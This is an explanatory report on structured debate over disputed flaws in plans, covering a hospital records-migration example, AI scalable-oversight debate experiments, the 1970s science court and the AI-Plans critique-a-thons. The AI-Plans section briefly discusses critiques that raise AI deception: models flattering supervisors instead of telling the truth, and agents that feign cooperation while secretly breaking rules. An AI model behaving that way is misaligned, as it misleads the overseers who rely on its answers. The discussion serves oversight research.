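# Structured debate over disputed flaws in plans

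## What it means to debate a flaw in a plan

In a structured debate, one side argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a judge decides after hearing both. When the debate is about a plan, the claim is usually that something in the plan will fail or cause harm. Such a claim is an *alleged flaw*. It becomes a *contested flaw* when informed people dispute its truth, its importance or both. Planning groups, scientists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried versions of structured debate, with different rules and for different reasons.

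### A hospital's weekend

Suppose a hospital plans to move its patient records to a new computer system over a weekend. Staff will stop entering data in the old system on Friday evening, technicians will copy the records across, and the wards will start using the new system on Monday morning. A reviewer objects that, if the new system fails, staff could not return to the old one by Monday, and the project manager disagrees.

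Hospitals do work to timetables like this. UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, began its switch on a Saturday in October 2026, and within days patients were complaining of long waits and trouble with its app, according to WPXI's *UPMC patients report problems with new electronic health record system* (2026). At Calderdale and Huddersfield, an English hospital trust, the switch ran from Friday 28 April 2017 to the following Tuesday morning. A failed software test delayed the final decision to turn the system on until 7 p.m. on Sunday, according to Griffin's *EPR Lessons Learnt* (2017). If the deadline had been Monday morning, a failure after that decision would have left the trust one night to go back to the old system.

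The reviewer and the project manager could disagree about whether the claim is true, how much it matters, or whether some repair would fix the flaw. They may not have noticed which of these they disagree about.

Whether a claim is true depends partly on its wording. "Return to the old system" might mean that nurses can log in and read Friday's records, or that they can work normally with everything their colleagues entered over the weekend. At the clinic in *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic*, staff could still read the old records after the cut-off but could not add to them, and some of the data had not yet reached the new system. Going back from that position also requires a way to move the newest entries into the old system. The return can be slow. The Swedish region Västra Götaland launched a new records system on Tuesday 12 November 2024,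 decided that Friday to return to its old ones, and took until the following Wednesday to do so, as Dannapfel, Axelsson and Gustavsson (2026) recount in *The emperor's new clothes*.

*Importance* is how much a flaw would matter to the plan's success if it were real. If the return would take until Wednesday, that is grave if the wards have nothing else to work with, but much less so if they can work from paper charts for two days. Calderdale had printed packs ready for the hours without a system, and Griffin judged that they worked well. But some departments later went back to paper without permission, which left some patients with disjointed records. So two people could agree on how long a return takes and still argue about whether it should stop the launch.

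A repair changes the plan so that the flaw no longer applies. The hospital could rehearse a return two weeks earlier, or set a time on Sunday after which nobody switches anything on. *Electronic medical record implementation in a large healthcare system* describes a real case in which a hospital committee identified errors in transferring drug allergy data as one of the greatest dangers of its launch. The committee added double-checks by a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, plus audits by the quality department. Debaters can still dispute whether such checks remove the danger or only reduce it, and the checks take up staff time in a week when there is little to spare. A repair also doesn't prove the reviewer wrong. It produces a second version of the plan, and the judge has to know which version is being debated.

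### Why nobody can look up the answer

*Ground truth* is an answer known independently of the debate, against which researchers can check the judge's verdict. Most experiments with AI debaters depend on it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) debate questions from existing test sets, and scored the judge against the answers supplied with them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In both cases, the researchers could calculate what percentage of verdicts were right.

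On the Friday before the switch, the hospital has no such answer to check against. The plan is untried, and the claim is conditional. If the new system works, nobody will attempt a return, and the weekend won't show whether one was possible. Heeding a warning can also prevent anyone from testing it. Royal Cornwall Hospitals, another English trust, postponed its June 2026 launch after a 60-day review left the board without enough assurance that care would be safe across all areas (HTN, *Royal Cornwall Hospitals to delay EPR go-live*, 2026). Nobody can now find out whether a June launch would have harmed anyone. Even if the hospital does attempt a return, the result of one weekend can't show whether a judge was right to give it a 70 percent chance of working.

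Parts of the claim can still be checked. Technicians can restore a copy of the data and time how long it takes. Calderdale had to reload its future appointments after the launch, and Griffin thought that more hands-on testing by operational experts could have caught the failures earlier. But Griffin added that people become real experts in a system only once they are using it, while the hospital needs their expertise long before the launch. Someone judging a plan usually has some tested facts and some experience from other places, and must rely on argument for the rest.

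### The parts of a debate

Somebody first has to write the claim down precisely enough for a judge to rule on it. "The fallback is weak" is too vague, but a judge could rule on the claim that if the hospital abandons the new system at midnight on Sunday, ward staff will not be able to read and update every inpatient's record in the old one by 8 a.m. on Monday.

The *proposer* puts forward a plan or, in some experiments, an answer to a question, and defends it. The *critic* argues that the alleged flaw in the plan is real, or that the answer is wrong. They take turns, with a limit on the length or number of turns. The *judge*, who may be a person, a panel or an AI model, reads the arguments and decides who is right.

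A debate also needs a decision rule. The rule sets what the judge delivers (a yes or no, a probability, or a recommendation), what happens next, and which side loses if the judge remains unsure. Royal Cornwall's board put the burden of proof on the plan. It delayed because it lacked assurance, and nobody had to prove that June would be dangerous. If the burden had been on the critic, the same doubt could have led the board to go ahead.

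Michael and colleagues ran a procedure with all of these parts, using human debaters. The judge began by stating how probable each of two answers seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, after which judge and debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotations from the story. The judge's final probabilities were the verdict, and the judge's score was

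S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who was right, certain and finished at once would score zero; every other score is negative. Over many debates, judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe. The second term puts a price on patience. For a judge with 90 percent on the correct answer, another round pays for itself only if it lifts that figure to about 93. Each debater scored the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, with no charge for length, so that a debater who expected to lose had no reason to hurry the end.

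A hospital could copy most of this. It could not copy the judge's score, because on Friday nobody knows which answer p belongs to.

### What the designer has to choose

Participants with *assigned sides* must argue the side they are given, whatever they believe. Michael and colleagues assigned sides at random. Assigning sides ensures that somebody argues against the plan even where colleagues would rather not annoy the project manager, and planning groups have long practised a form of it as devil's advocacy. But a critic assigned to object does so just as firmly to a sound plan as to a bad one, so the judge learns nothing about the plan from the mere fact that someone objected.

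The alternative is to let debaters choose what to argue. Kenton and colleagues also studied an "open" debate, in which one AI debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) went further by letting the critic agree or disagree with the proposer's solution. At the hospital, a critic who studied the restore times and found them convincing could then say so, and the judge would learn something from that.

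The two sides can write simultaneously, without seeing each other's latest argument, or take turns. Taking turns lets the project manager answer the objection the critic actually made, but whoever speaks last goes unanswered. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in how often the judge was right. However, their debates were about questions with two fixed answers, and an argument over a fallback may depend more on a reply to one specific point. The time a debater takes to write can also hint at which side is wrong. Michael and colleagues withheld both speeches until both were in, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer.

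*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as requiring each side to defend its initial answer to the end, so the judge always faces a disagreement. In the alternative it proposes, each participant may adopt the other's answer after any exchange, and the discussion concentrates on the *crux*, the disputed point whose resolution would change a participant's conclusion. For the hospital, the crux might be whether technicians can copy the weekend's new entries back into the old system. If the project manager finds out that they cannot, conceding saves everyone time. The danger is that both sides settle on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

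A concession can also be partial. The project manager might grant that a return would take until Wednesday but argue that paper charts will do until then. The debate then shifts from whether the flaw is real to how much it matters. Someone has to keep track of such moves. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which deals with AI agents arguing over scientific hypotheses, includes instructions for an AI model that does this. The model splits each critique into separate demands and labels each one as answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped, without ruling on who is right. This restriction is sensible because the project manager might overlook a mistaken objection or give a long but poor answer to a sound one.

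### Procedures that resemble debate

A reviewer's memo that nobody has to answer is one-sided criticism. Staff in Västra Götaland described something similar when Dannapfel and colleagues interviewed them four months after the failed launch. They said their concerns had often been dismissed or met with promises of a later fix. They had just lived through the failure, so their memories are weak evidence of how good the warnings were at the time. But by their account, they had no neutral judge to turn to, because the senior managers who could have halted the launch were the people they felt were not listening.

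AI experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody argues the other side. At the hospital, the project manager would brief the board alone. Michael and colleagues gave their adviser the wrong answer to defend half of the time, and doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. In *open consultancy*, the adviser picks the answer. This is closer to the hospital's situation, since project managers generally believe in their plans. A sincerely mistaken adviser may be no easier to catch than one told to argue a false case.

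In a group discussion that ends in a vote, the people who argue also decide. Some AI researchers also use "debate" for this format, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and the majority answer wins. Elasky and colleagues distinguish it from debate in which participants address a judge. The difference matters for the Monday claim because people who have spent two years on the new system can outvote the one technician who knows how the backups work. Griffin praised Calderdale's decision calls as inclusive and willing to hear all viewpoints. A debate before a judge would also require someone assigned to argue for delay and someone else to rule on it.

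### Why AI researchers took it up

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of their output, and those judgements stop being useful once people cannot tell good work from work that only looks good. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people or weaker AI models supervise more capable AI systems. Researchers proposed debate as one such method in 2018. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that people may be unable to judge efficiently what a system does once it matches or exceeds human ability across many tasks, so a second system of similar strength points out the flaws and a human judge decides who is right. Elasky and colleagues name long-horizon planning as one of the areas they ultimately care about, but they ran their experiments on programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer can verify the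 answer. They leave open whether the benefit extends to work that no computer can check.

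## Arguing one claim at a time: the science court and AI-Plans

Long before there were AI debaters, people were looking for ways to settle claims that nobody could look up. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory in Massachusetts, proposed an institution in which scientists would argue opposite sides of a technical dispute before other scientists. Journalists later called it the science court. In 2023 AI-Plans.com, a website that collects proposals for making AI safe, held contests in which pairs of volunteers argued over alleged flaws in those proposals. In both procedures, people argue about only one claim from a larger dispute.

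### The science court's procedure

Kantrowitz was dissatisfied with the scientific committees that advised governments. Governments had to make what he called mixed decisions, part science and part politics or morals, before scientists had reached a consensus. Committee members often had preconceived ideas, and the committees were not publicly accountable. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes his proposal to separate the scientific question from the political one, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. He added cross-examination in 1975. In 1976, a Ford administration task force that he chaired published a detailed version, *Science Court Experiment*, in the journal *Science*.

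A government body that had to choose between conflicting scientific claims would sponsor and fund the hearing. Interested groups would offer to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as agencies choose contractors. The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields, able to follow the arguments but not involved in the dispute. A neutral referee would run the hearing, which the public could attend.

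Before the hearing, each side would write its case as a list of factual statements. Martin (1979) suggests in *Can Government Deal with Science?* that the underlying question in a dispute over saccharin would be whether it causes cancer in humans, to what degree and under what circumstances. Each side would then accept or challenge every statement on the other's list. Accepted statements would stand, and only the challenged ones would go to the judges. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who sat on the task force, thought this listing of agreed facts was the group's most important addition to the original idea. Mazur (1993) points out in *The Science Court* that policymakers would have something useful before any debate began.

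At the hearing, the advocates would present their evidence and question each other. The task force had not decided how much of this should happen in writing. In an interview for Physics Today's *Funds per physicist drop at PhD-granting universities* (1976), Kantrowitz said that written arguments would avoid "the petty drama of verbal clashes", and that he planned a series of experiments to find the right mix. Martin cared less about the form than about making opponents answer each other. He complained that learned authors often reach opposite conclusions without addressing one another's arguments.

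The judges' report would list the unchallenged statements, the judges' findings on the challenged ones, and the points on which nobody knew enough to make a finding. It would not recommend banning or allowing saccharin.

### Facts without values

Mazur had explained the reason for that last restriction in his similar 1973 proposal. Scientists may be especially qualified to say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they have no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for its electricity. Martin worried that if the same people answered both questions, their opinions on the second would carry more authority because of their expertise on the first.

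Under this rule, a science court could hear the claim that the hospital's ward staff won't be able to update patient records in the old system by 8 a.m. on Monday. It could also estimate how many patients might receive a wrong dose if the wards spent two days on paper charts, but it would have to leave the hospital's board to decide whether that number was too high to go ahead. So the court could settle whether an alleged flaw was real and supply some of the facts about its importance.

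Martin also saw that value judgements can enter earlier. If a mathematical model needs a number that nobody knows, whoever fills it in has decided how to proceed in ignorance. Martin considered this a policy decision, even when it looks technical. He would allow such assumptions, but he wanted the report to point them out and show how they affected the certainty of the answer.

### What the trials found

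About 250 people discussed the proposal at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a test. After Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, the White House had other priorities, and the full-scale federal trial never took place. The evidence comes from smaller attempts.

Mazur tried out the early steps in a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines endanger health. Scientists from the two sides had appeared at the same regulatory hearings in New York State but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who thought the fields were hazardous, gave Mazur a list of factual claims, which he passed to their opponents. The opponents called the claims vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote them, and the other side generally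 thought the new list stated the dispute much better. One side also discovered that it had misunderstood the other's position. Rewording claims to be less extreme or more specific resolved some disagreements. Mazur stopped there, so no judge heard the remaining ones.

Kantrowitz later held hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, a residential area in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur reports that the hearings worked well, though they were more like a college seminar than a court of law.

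The trial most like a debate about plans took place in spring 1977, when US energy officials evaluated eleven alternative designs for fusion reactors. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) describes the process. Each design had advocates, most of whom had helped to develop it, and critics, whose job was to find the crucial problems in its physics and technology. Panel members then scored the design on how much they trusted the physics, how much they trusted engineers to develop the necessary technology, and how desirable the finished reactor would be. Desirability is partly a question of values, so the officials did not strictly follow Kantrowitz's rule.

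James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased with the trial. Some critics came to support the advocates' position when shown convincing evidence, which would be inappropriate for a lawyer representing a client. Other critics did not fully understand the role or did not take it seriously enough. Decker also thought that the examination of individual issues was a more important result than the overall scores. The officials had chosen the procedure because they expected ordinary peer review to take too long, so there was no peer-reviewed verdict to compare with the panel's, and we can't tell whether the panel picked better reactors than peer review would have.

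Two utilities wanted to build a 172-mile power line across western Minnesota, much of it over farmland. In March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's effects on health and safety, and the utilities wanted the court to keep to that subject. The farmers wanted it to consider whether the line was needed and where else it could run, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich rejected their terms, and the court never met. Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed farmers who had joined the protest and concluded that they had protested less over health than over having to give up their land without consent for a social need they doubted.

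Casper had warned of this kind of trouble in 1976, arguing that choosing which questions matter already involves political and value judgements. This puzzled Mazur, because in his experience people could always separate the facts from the policy. They could ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made the neighbours ill without deciding what anyone should do about it. But Casper's objection was about choosing the question, and Mazur's trials suggest that people can word a question factually once they have agreed to debate it. The farmers accepted the wording but thought it was the wrong question to debate.

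Kantrowitz said the effort failed because the governor of Minnesota, unlike the energy officials, lacked the power to impose a procedure. In every case Mazur knew of, the side that was losing the policy fight wanted a hearing, and the side that was winning had to be talked into it. The editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* reported that the mere possibility of a science court had pushed medical societies to agree on guidelines for breast X-rays.

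### Did the court need judges?

Some of the strongest objections concerned the judges. Richard Talbott argued that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute would probably already have firm views on it. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, thought adversarial hearings were ill-suited to finding the truth because they put fairness and due process first. Others feared that the public would treat the court's findings as final and overlook the qualifications, and that scientists who disagreed would find it harder to get funding. Jurs describes these criticisms at length. The university trials could do little to test them, since nobody had reason to treat a campus seminar's ruling as final.

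Mazur came to think that the court could do without judges, though for another reason. In his experience, existing knowledge was never enough to resolve the few claims still in dispute at the end, usually because suitable data were lacking. Judges would only have marked each one "not answerable". He proposed keeping the referee and publishing two lists, one of the facts the sides agreed on and one of those they disputed.

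Mazur based this on a few small trials that he or his colleagues had run, and he assumed that judges would have seen the same gaps in the data as he did. His proposal also suits a policymaker who can wait. Martin pointed out that making a decision can matter more for politicians than making the correct one, and he wanted any procedure to include an estimate of how reliable its educated guesses were. The hospital's board has to decide by Sunday night. Hearing that the data are lacking wouldn't help it decide, but it could use a judge's estimate that the chance of a failed return is 30 percent.

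### Swapping sides at AI-Plans

AI-Plans had judges, but they did not decide who won the debates. The site lists papers and posts about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and invites users to note each one's strengths and "vulnerabilities". In September 2023 it announced a "critique-a-thon" with a $1,000 prize fund, meant to set a high standard for this feedback.

Under the published schedule, participants first spent two days improving a general list of vulnerabilities and drawing up a matching list of strengths. Each then chose a few plans and labelled each one with up to five strengths or vulnerabilities, giving evidence from the plan and a percentage confidence for every label. Next they debated the labels in pairs, with one partner defending a label and the other questioning it. When the label was a vulnerability, its defender was what this report calls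 the critic. After a day the partners swapped sides, and then they wrote a concise summary of the position they had reached.

Afterwards everyone changed partners and repeated the exercise. Participants also checked their partners' reasoning for faulty logic, questionable assumptions and missing evidence. Experts then had two weeks to judge the critiques on accuracy, evidence, insight and communication.

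The December event was shorter. According to *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* (2023), participants could add critiques to the site until 16 December, with separate prizes for those who added the most, excluding critiques with negative vote scores. That left two days for debate. Pairs argued on the first day, then swapped sides and wrote up the claim on the second. Participants did not change partners or have a separate round of feedback.

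The organisers had partners swap sides because someone who knows little about a topic may lose to a better-informed partner even when the evidence favours their side. After the swap, they can use the partner's best points, hear how the partner answers them, and decide whether those points belong in the write-up. The science court dealt with unequal knowledge by choosing advocates who already knew the subject and had usually taken a side. Advocates with a stake in the result may be slow to admit that they are wrong. With two volunteers, the risk is that both miss something the plan's author would quickly have told them.

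The rules gave those authors no special role in the debates but did not bar them from entering. NicholasKees and janus won second prize in December for a critique of their own plan, *Cyborgism*.

The judges read only the write-ups, so a participant could lose every exchange and still win a prize by learning from the defeat. Sometimes both sides of the debate are still visible in the text. A December entrant called Alvin criticised a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to use AI systems only if mathematical proofs guarantee their safety. Alvin objected that proofs rely on simplified descriptions of the world, and that a superintelligent AI might exploit the differences between those descriptions and reality. Alvin then granted that a proof holds as long as its assumptions do, and that developers could keep the AI inside a computer environment whose properties they can guarantee, but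 replied that rare failures still matter if people have only one chance to get things right. As a compromise, Alvin suggested that a proof of *sufficient* safety might be feasible where a proof of complete safety is not.

### Four judges and one critique

AI-Plans removed the critics' names before sending the December entries to its judges. The judges were Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI; Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind; Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT; Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who headed the AI unit at the French organisation EffiSciences; and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab. Not all of them judged every entry.

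Four of them gave scores out of ten to two critiques of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper by OpenAI. Its researchers had trained a large AI model on answers from a smaller, less capable one to see whether the large model could outperform the small one. They meant this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

| Judge | Critique by Momom2 and AIPanic | Critique by Tetraspace |
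|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | accuracy 9, communication 9 | communication 5 |
| Segerie | accuracy 7, communication 7 | accuracy 4.5, communication 4 |
| Anonymous judge | accuracy 4, communication 6 | accuracy 2, communication 3 |
| Soares | overall 2 | overall 3 |
| Published mean | 6.286 | 3.583 |

Momom2 and AIPanic had praised the paper's experiments and its caution. They also wrote that its chess test was nearly irrelevant, that the models had probably seen some of the test material in training, and that nobody could yet tell whether the method would keep improving. Of the judges, Segerie agreed with this analysis apart from some minor points, while the anonymous judge called it far too pessimistic. The student had not simply imitated its teacher's errors, which the anonymous judge considered substantial evidence against the well-known worry that a model will learn to predict what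 its supervisor would say instead of what is true.

Soares thought the critique was wrong about chess, but he mainly objected that it missed what mattered. He wanted to know how the method might help prevent AI from killing everyone, and which hard parts of that problem it wouldn't address. This objection would stand even if every sentence of the critique were proved correct.

Soares was also the only judge to prefer Tetraspace's critique. Tetraspace argued that when supervisors judge correctly, an honest model and a flattering one give the same answers, so training on those answers cannot distinguish between the two models. Soares thought this at least tried to address the deeper problem. Segerie found the critique unclearly written, and the anonymous judge thought it used the wrong concepts.

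The organisers calculated the published mean of 6.286 by averaging all the scores together. Soares gave one score where the other judges gave two, so he had half as much weight as each of them. Weighting the judges equally would have given 5.75. The 6.286 was enough for third prize, although the same results list two critiques by Alvin with higher means, 6.4 and 6.7.

Alvin's critique of safety proofs divided the judges even more. Segerie gave it 8.5 for accuracy and Soares gave it 0. Soares called it "the wrong critique" because, in his view, nothing one could prove about a capable AI program would show it to be safe. He did not identify a false statement in it, so a score for accuracy could reflect a judgment about relevance. Park declined to rate the critique because Tegmark was his mentor.

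Some of the disagreement arose because each entry contained several claims but received one set of scores. The anonymous judge gave the winning critique, Lorenzo Venieri's analysis of a method for training AI on human preferences, 5 for accuracy. The judge had found a lot of useful information in it, but also several false or ungrounded claims, worth 0 each. Venieri can't work out from the 5 which claims to withdraw. Under the science court's rules, the opposing side would have marked each statement it disputed, and the judges would have ruled on those one by one.

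### Whether debate made the critiques better

Neither critique-a-thon had a control group, so nobody knows whether the debates improved the critiques. People who spend several days on a text usually improve it even without an opponent. AI-Plans did narrow down the critiques. After one event, its founder, Kabir Kumar, reported that participants had submitted and refined more than 40 critiques and that 11 final ones were ready for judging.

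Two entries in the December results look a little like an original and its revision. Aayush criticised a paper on social norms for ignoring the possibility that AI agents would follow trivial rules to seem cooperative and then secretly break important ones. Another participant, Sanyer, entered an expanded version of the same point, with a reference and a paragraph on why it mattered. Segerie scored the longer version one point lower for both accuracy and communication, and Soares gave both versions 3. This is a single case, and the results don't show whether a debate influenced the changes.

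A proper test would have had half the pairs spend the same two days improving their critiques together without taking sides. The judges would have scored both sets without knowing which was which. They would also have needed to agree beforehand whether a true but unimportant criticism deserves a high mark. Otherwise, the gap between Segerie and Soares could easily hide any effect of the debates.

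## How a debate's outcome differs from a flaw score

Outside its contests, AI-Plans ranked plans by adding up users' votes on the critiques, and a plan with fewer points against it ranked higher. A critique counted whether or not anyone had answered it. In a debate, the judge hears the answer before deciding and may therefore rank the same plans differently, though this depends largely on what the judge has to record at the end.

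### Adding up votes

*An overview of the points system* (2023), posted by one of the site's builders under the name Iknownothing, describes a draft of the scoring. Each upvote added points to a criticism and each downvote removed them. A user's karma, a score earned through past contributions, multiplied the vote. A plan's total was the sum of the points on all its criticisms. The draft's example is an imaginary plan with four criticisms, which have 20, 12, 12 and 10 points. These add up to 54, but Iknownothing gave the total as 42, apparently counting only one of the twelves.

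By January 2024, the site also counted a plan's strengths. In a funding request from that month, AI-Plans described a plan's score as the summed scores of its strength critiques minus the summed scores of its vulnerability critiques. New plans always started at the top. The site then had over 100 plans and over 150 critiques, or roughly one or two critiques per plan, so a plan's rank could depend heavily on who happened to read it.

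Seth Herd, commenting on the 2023 draft, approved of voting on critiques but not of using the votes to rank plans, because "good critiques are not the same as severe problems with the plan". An excellent critique of a minor flaw deserves upvotes, but those upvotes would lower the rank of an otherwise excellent plan. Subtracting votes on vulnerabilities from votes on strengths doesn't solve this, since votes on a strength may also reward a good description of something trivial.

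Another commenter, Zoltan Foris, had once run a similar system and expected people to upvote more readily than they downvote. Foris worried that people who wrote bad critiques would accumulate karma, and Iknownothing agreed. Plans would suffer too, because almost any critique, however weak, would get a positive score and count against the plan. At the hospital, a witty complaint about the printers could take more points off a launch plan than an obscure note about the backups.

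### How AI researchers label critiques

Researchers who train AI models to find flaws also need to grade the results. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of short texts. Human labellers answered yes or no to whether a summary had any flaws and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. For example, one summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom. A critique that the summary should have mentioned the kingdom was in a video game was marked valid and helpful.

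In another experiment, labellers looked for flaws themselves and graded each one from minor to critical. They found about 50 percent more flaws when they could see the model's suggestions. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of major and critical ones also rose. Labellers with suggestions found flaws in 78 percent of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54 percent for those working alone, even though the summaries were no worse. A count of flaws therefore partly measures how hard the reviewers looked. A launch plan that an AI critic examined closely could have more valid flaws listed against it than a worse plan that one colleague skimmed.

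In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They describe two hypothetical critiques of the same faulty program. The first correctly identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the second raises two minor quibbles. Counting correct points would favor the second, two to one. McAleese and colleagues instead had contractors rate critiques from 1 to 7 on several features, including whether they covered every clear and severe problem, whether they caught a particular known bug, whether they contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful they were overall.

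The ratings separate a critique's usefulness from its number of correct points, but they describe the critique and not the program. A critique can be rated very helpful even if the bug it identifies hardly matters. The contractors also agreed with each other more when they could compare the critiques with a description of a known bug, and many of those bugs had been planted by other contractors. Nobody can give the hospital's board a comparable list of the flaws in its plan.

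*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test and the closest to judging plans. It used papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, with the results removed, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. It labelled a proposal high in soundness if reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and low if the average was 2 or less. It excluded papers with averages in between and those whose reviewers disagreed widely. This left 1,099 proposals with fairly clear labels, but removed many of the cases that people would have wanted to debate.

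Twelve AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then rated the soundness of each proposal as high or low. On average they approved 74.0 percent of the low-soundness proposals. When Ho and colleagues told the models to answer "low" unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong, wrong approvals fell to 19.9 percent. The share of high-soundness proposals that the models recognised also fell, from 91.8 to 36.2 percent, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

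The conference's reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, so Ho and colleagues also asked 12 researchers to label 327 proposals without seeing the results. Models given the ordinary instruction still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals these researchers labelled unsound. Newer models may do better. But the stricter instruction mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections, which would concern anyone who uses yes-or-no marks. GPT-5.4 could recognise a gross error, since its approval rate for 100 sound proposals fell from 77 to 1 percent after severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment were inserted. For subtler flaws, the mark depended heavily on how much doubt the model had been told to tolerate.

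### Two launch plans

Suppose the hospital has two launch plans to choose from. The following numbers are invented. Plan X has four minor flaws, such as a shortage of printers. Each is 90 percent likely to be real, and would cost 2 units if it were (a unit might be a day of lost work). Plan Y has one contested flaw, a slow return to the old system, which is 30 percent likely to be real and would cost 60 units. If the costs simply add up, the expected loss from a plan's flaws is

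L = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

where p is the probability that a flaw is real and c is what it would cost. For Plan X this gives 4 × 0.9 × 2 = 7.2, and for Plan Y 0.3 × 60 = 18.

Suppose a reviewer uses binary flaw scoring, marking each flaw as valid if it is more likely than not to be real. The reviewer marks four flaws as valid in Plan X and none in Plan Y, and so recommends Plan Y, even though its expected loss is two and a half times Plan X's.

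Then the hospital holds a debate on the contested flaw. The project manager presents a timed test of the return, the critic can't find much wrong with it, and the judge lowers the probability from 30 to 10 percent. Plan Y's expected loss falls to 6, which makes it the better plan.

| Measure | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid flaws, before the debate | 4 | 0 | Y |
| Expected loss, before the debate | 7.2 | 18 | X |
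| Valid flaws, after the debate | 4 | 0 | Y |
| Expected loss, after the debate | 7.2 | 6 | Y |

The count is now right only by luck, because the debate didn't change it. It would also have stayed the same if the critic had raised the probability to 49 percent and the expected loss to 29.4. To choose between these plans, the board needs to know whether the probability is above or below 12 percent, where the expected loss is 7.2 (0.12 × 60), not whether the flaw is more likely than not to be real.

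The project manager could also have disputed the flaw's importance instead of its 30 percent probability. If the judge accepted that paper charts would limit the damage to 20 units, the expected loss would again be 6. Yes-or-no marks for whether a flaw is real can't account for that argument.

Expected loss has its own weaknesses. It treats a 10 percent chance of losing 60 days as the same as losing 6 days for certain, but a hospital may fear one disastrous week more than several small nuisances. Flaws can also make each other worse, as when a shortage of printers matters much more because the wards need paper charts.

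### Scores without a debate

This arithmetic doesn't require a debate, since a reviewer could write "30 percent" and "60 units" on a form. AI-Plans collected similar numbers in its contests, starting with confidence percentages in September 2023. Some of the December critiques it published include an importance rating from 0 to 100. An entrant called TheAntithesis gave a 30 to the objection that one method of training AI on human preferences could settle on outcomes nobody wants. Lorenzo Venieri's entry on Constitutional AI, which trains models using a written list of principles, has ratings of 80 and 90 for "importance if true".

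The words "if true" let someone who doubts that a flaw is real still say how much it would matter. Multiplying importance by confidence would have largely met Herd's objection, but the site's ranking formula used neither number.

A debate can end in a yes or no. If the judge rules only that the slow return "has not been shown", the board can't tell whether the remaining probability is 10 percent or 45 percent. Comparing a debate that ends in probabilities with a checklist of valid flaws therefore changes both the method and the form of the result, and readers could credit the debate with an improvement that came from reporting probabilities.

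A fairer comparison would have two groups of judges estimate how likely each flaw is and how much harm it would do. One group would read the plan and the criticism, and the other would also read the replies. Giving the first group extra time with the plan would help rule out that the second did better only by thinking for longer. Any remaining difference would come from the debate's exchange of evidence and replies.

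A debate's outcome will probably differ from a flaw score, because a debate can bring out facts that a form might not. The critic may not know that the technicians have timed a return, but the project manager does and has good reason to mention it. The critic can then point out that they tested it with last month's data and none of the weekend's new entries. McAleese and colleagues noted a related limitation of their own work, that a single round of critique may be much weaker than a multi-step procedure such as debate.

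But the exchange can also mislead. A fluent project manager might persuade the judge to lower the probability to 10 percent when the evidence justified 50. The board would then record an expected loss of 6 instead of 30, and the calculation would look as careful as the correct one.

### Five facts and two arguments

In the hospital example, a count goes wrong because it ignores probability and cost. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein showed in *Debates and Decisions* (2001) that a count can be a poor guide even when every point is certain and equally important. In their model, a listener has to choose between two positions. Each of five facts, which they call aspects, supports one position or the other, and the position with at least three is right. Two debaters, one for each position, know all five aspects, and the listener knows none. The debaters cannot lie, and can mention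 only aspects that support their own side. The listener has time for two arguments in total.

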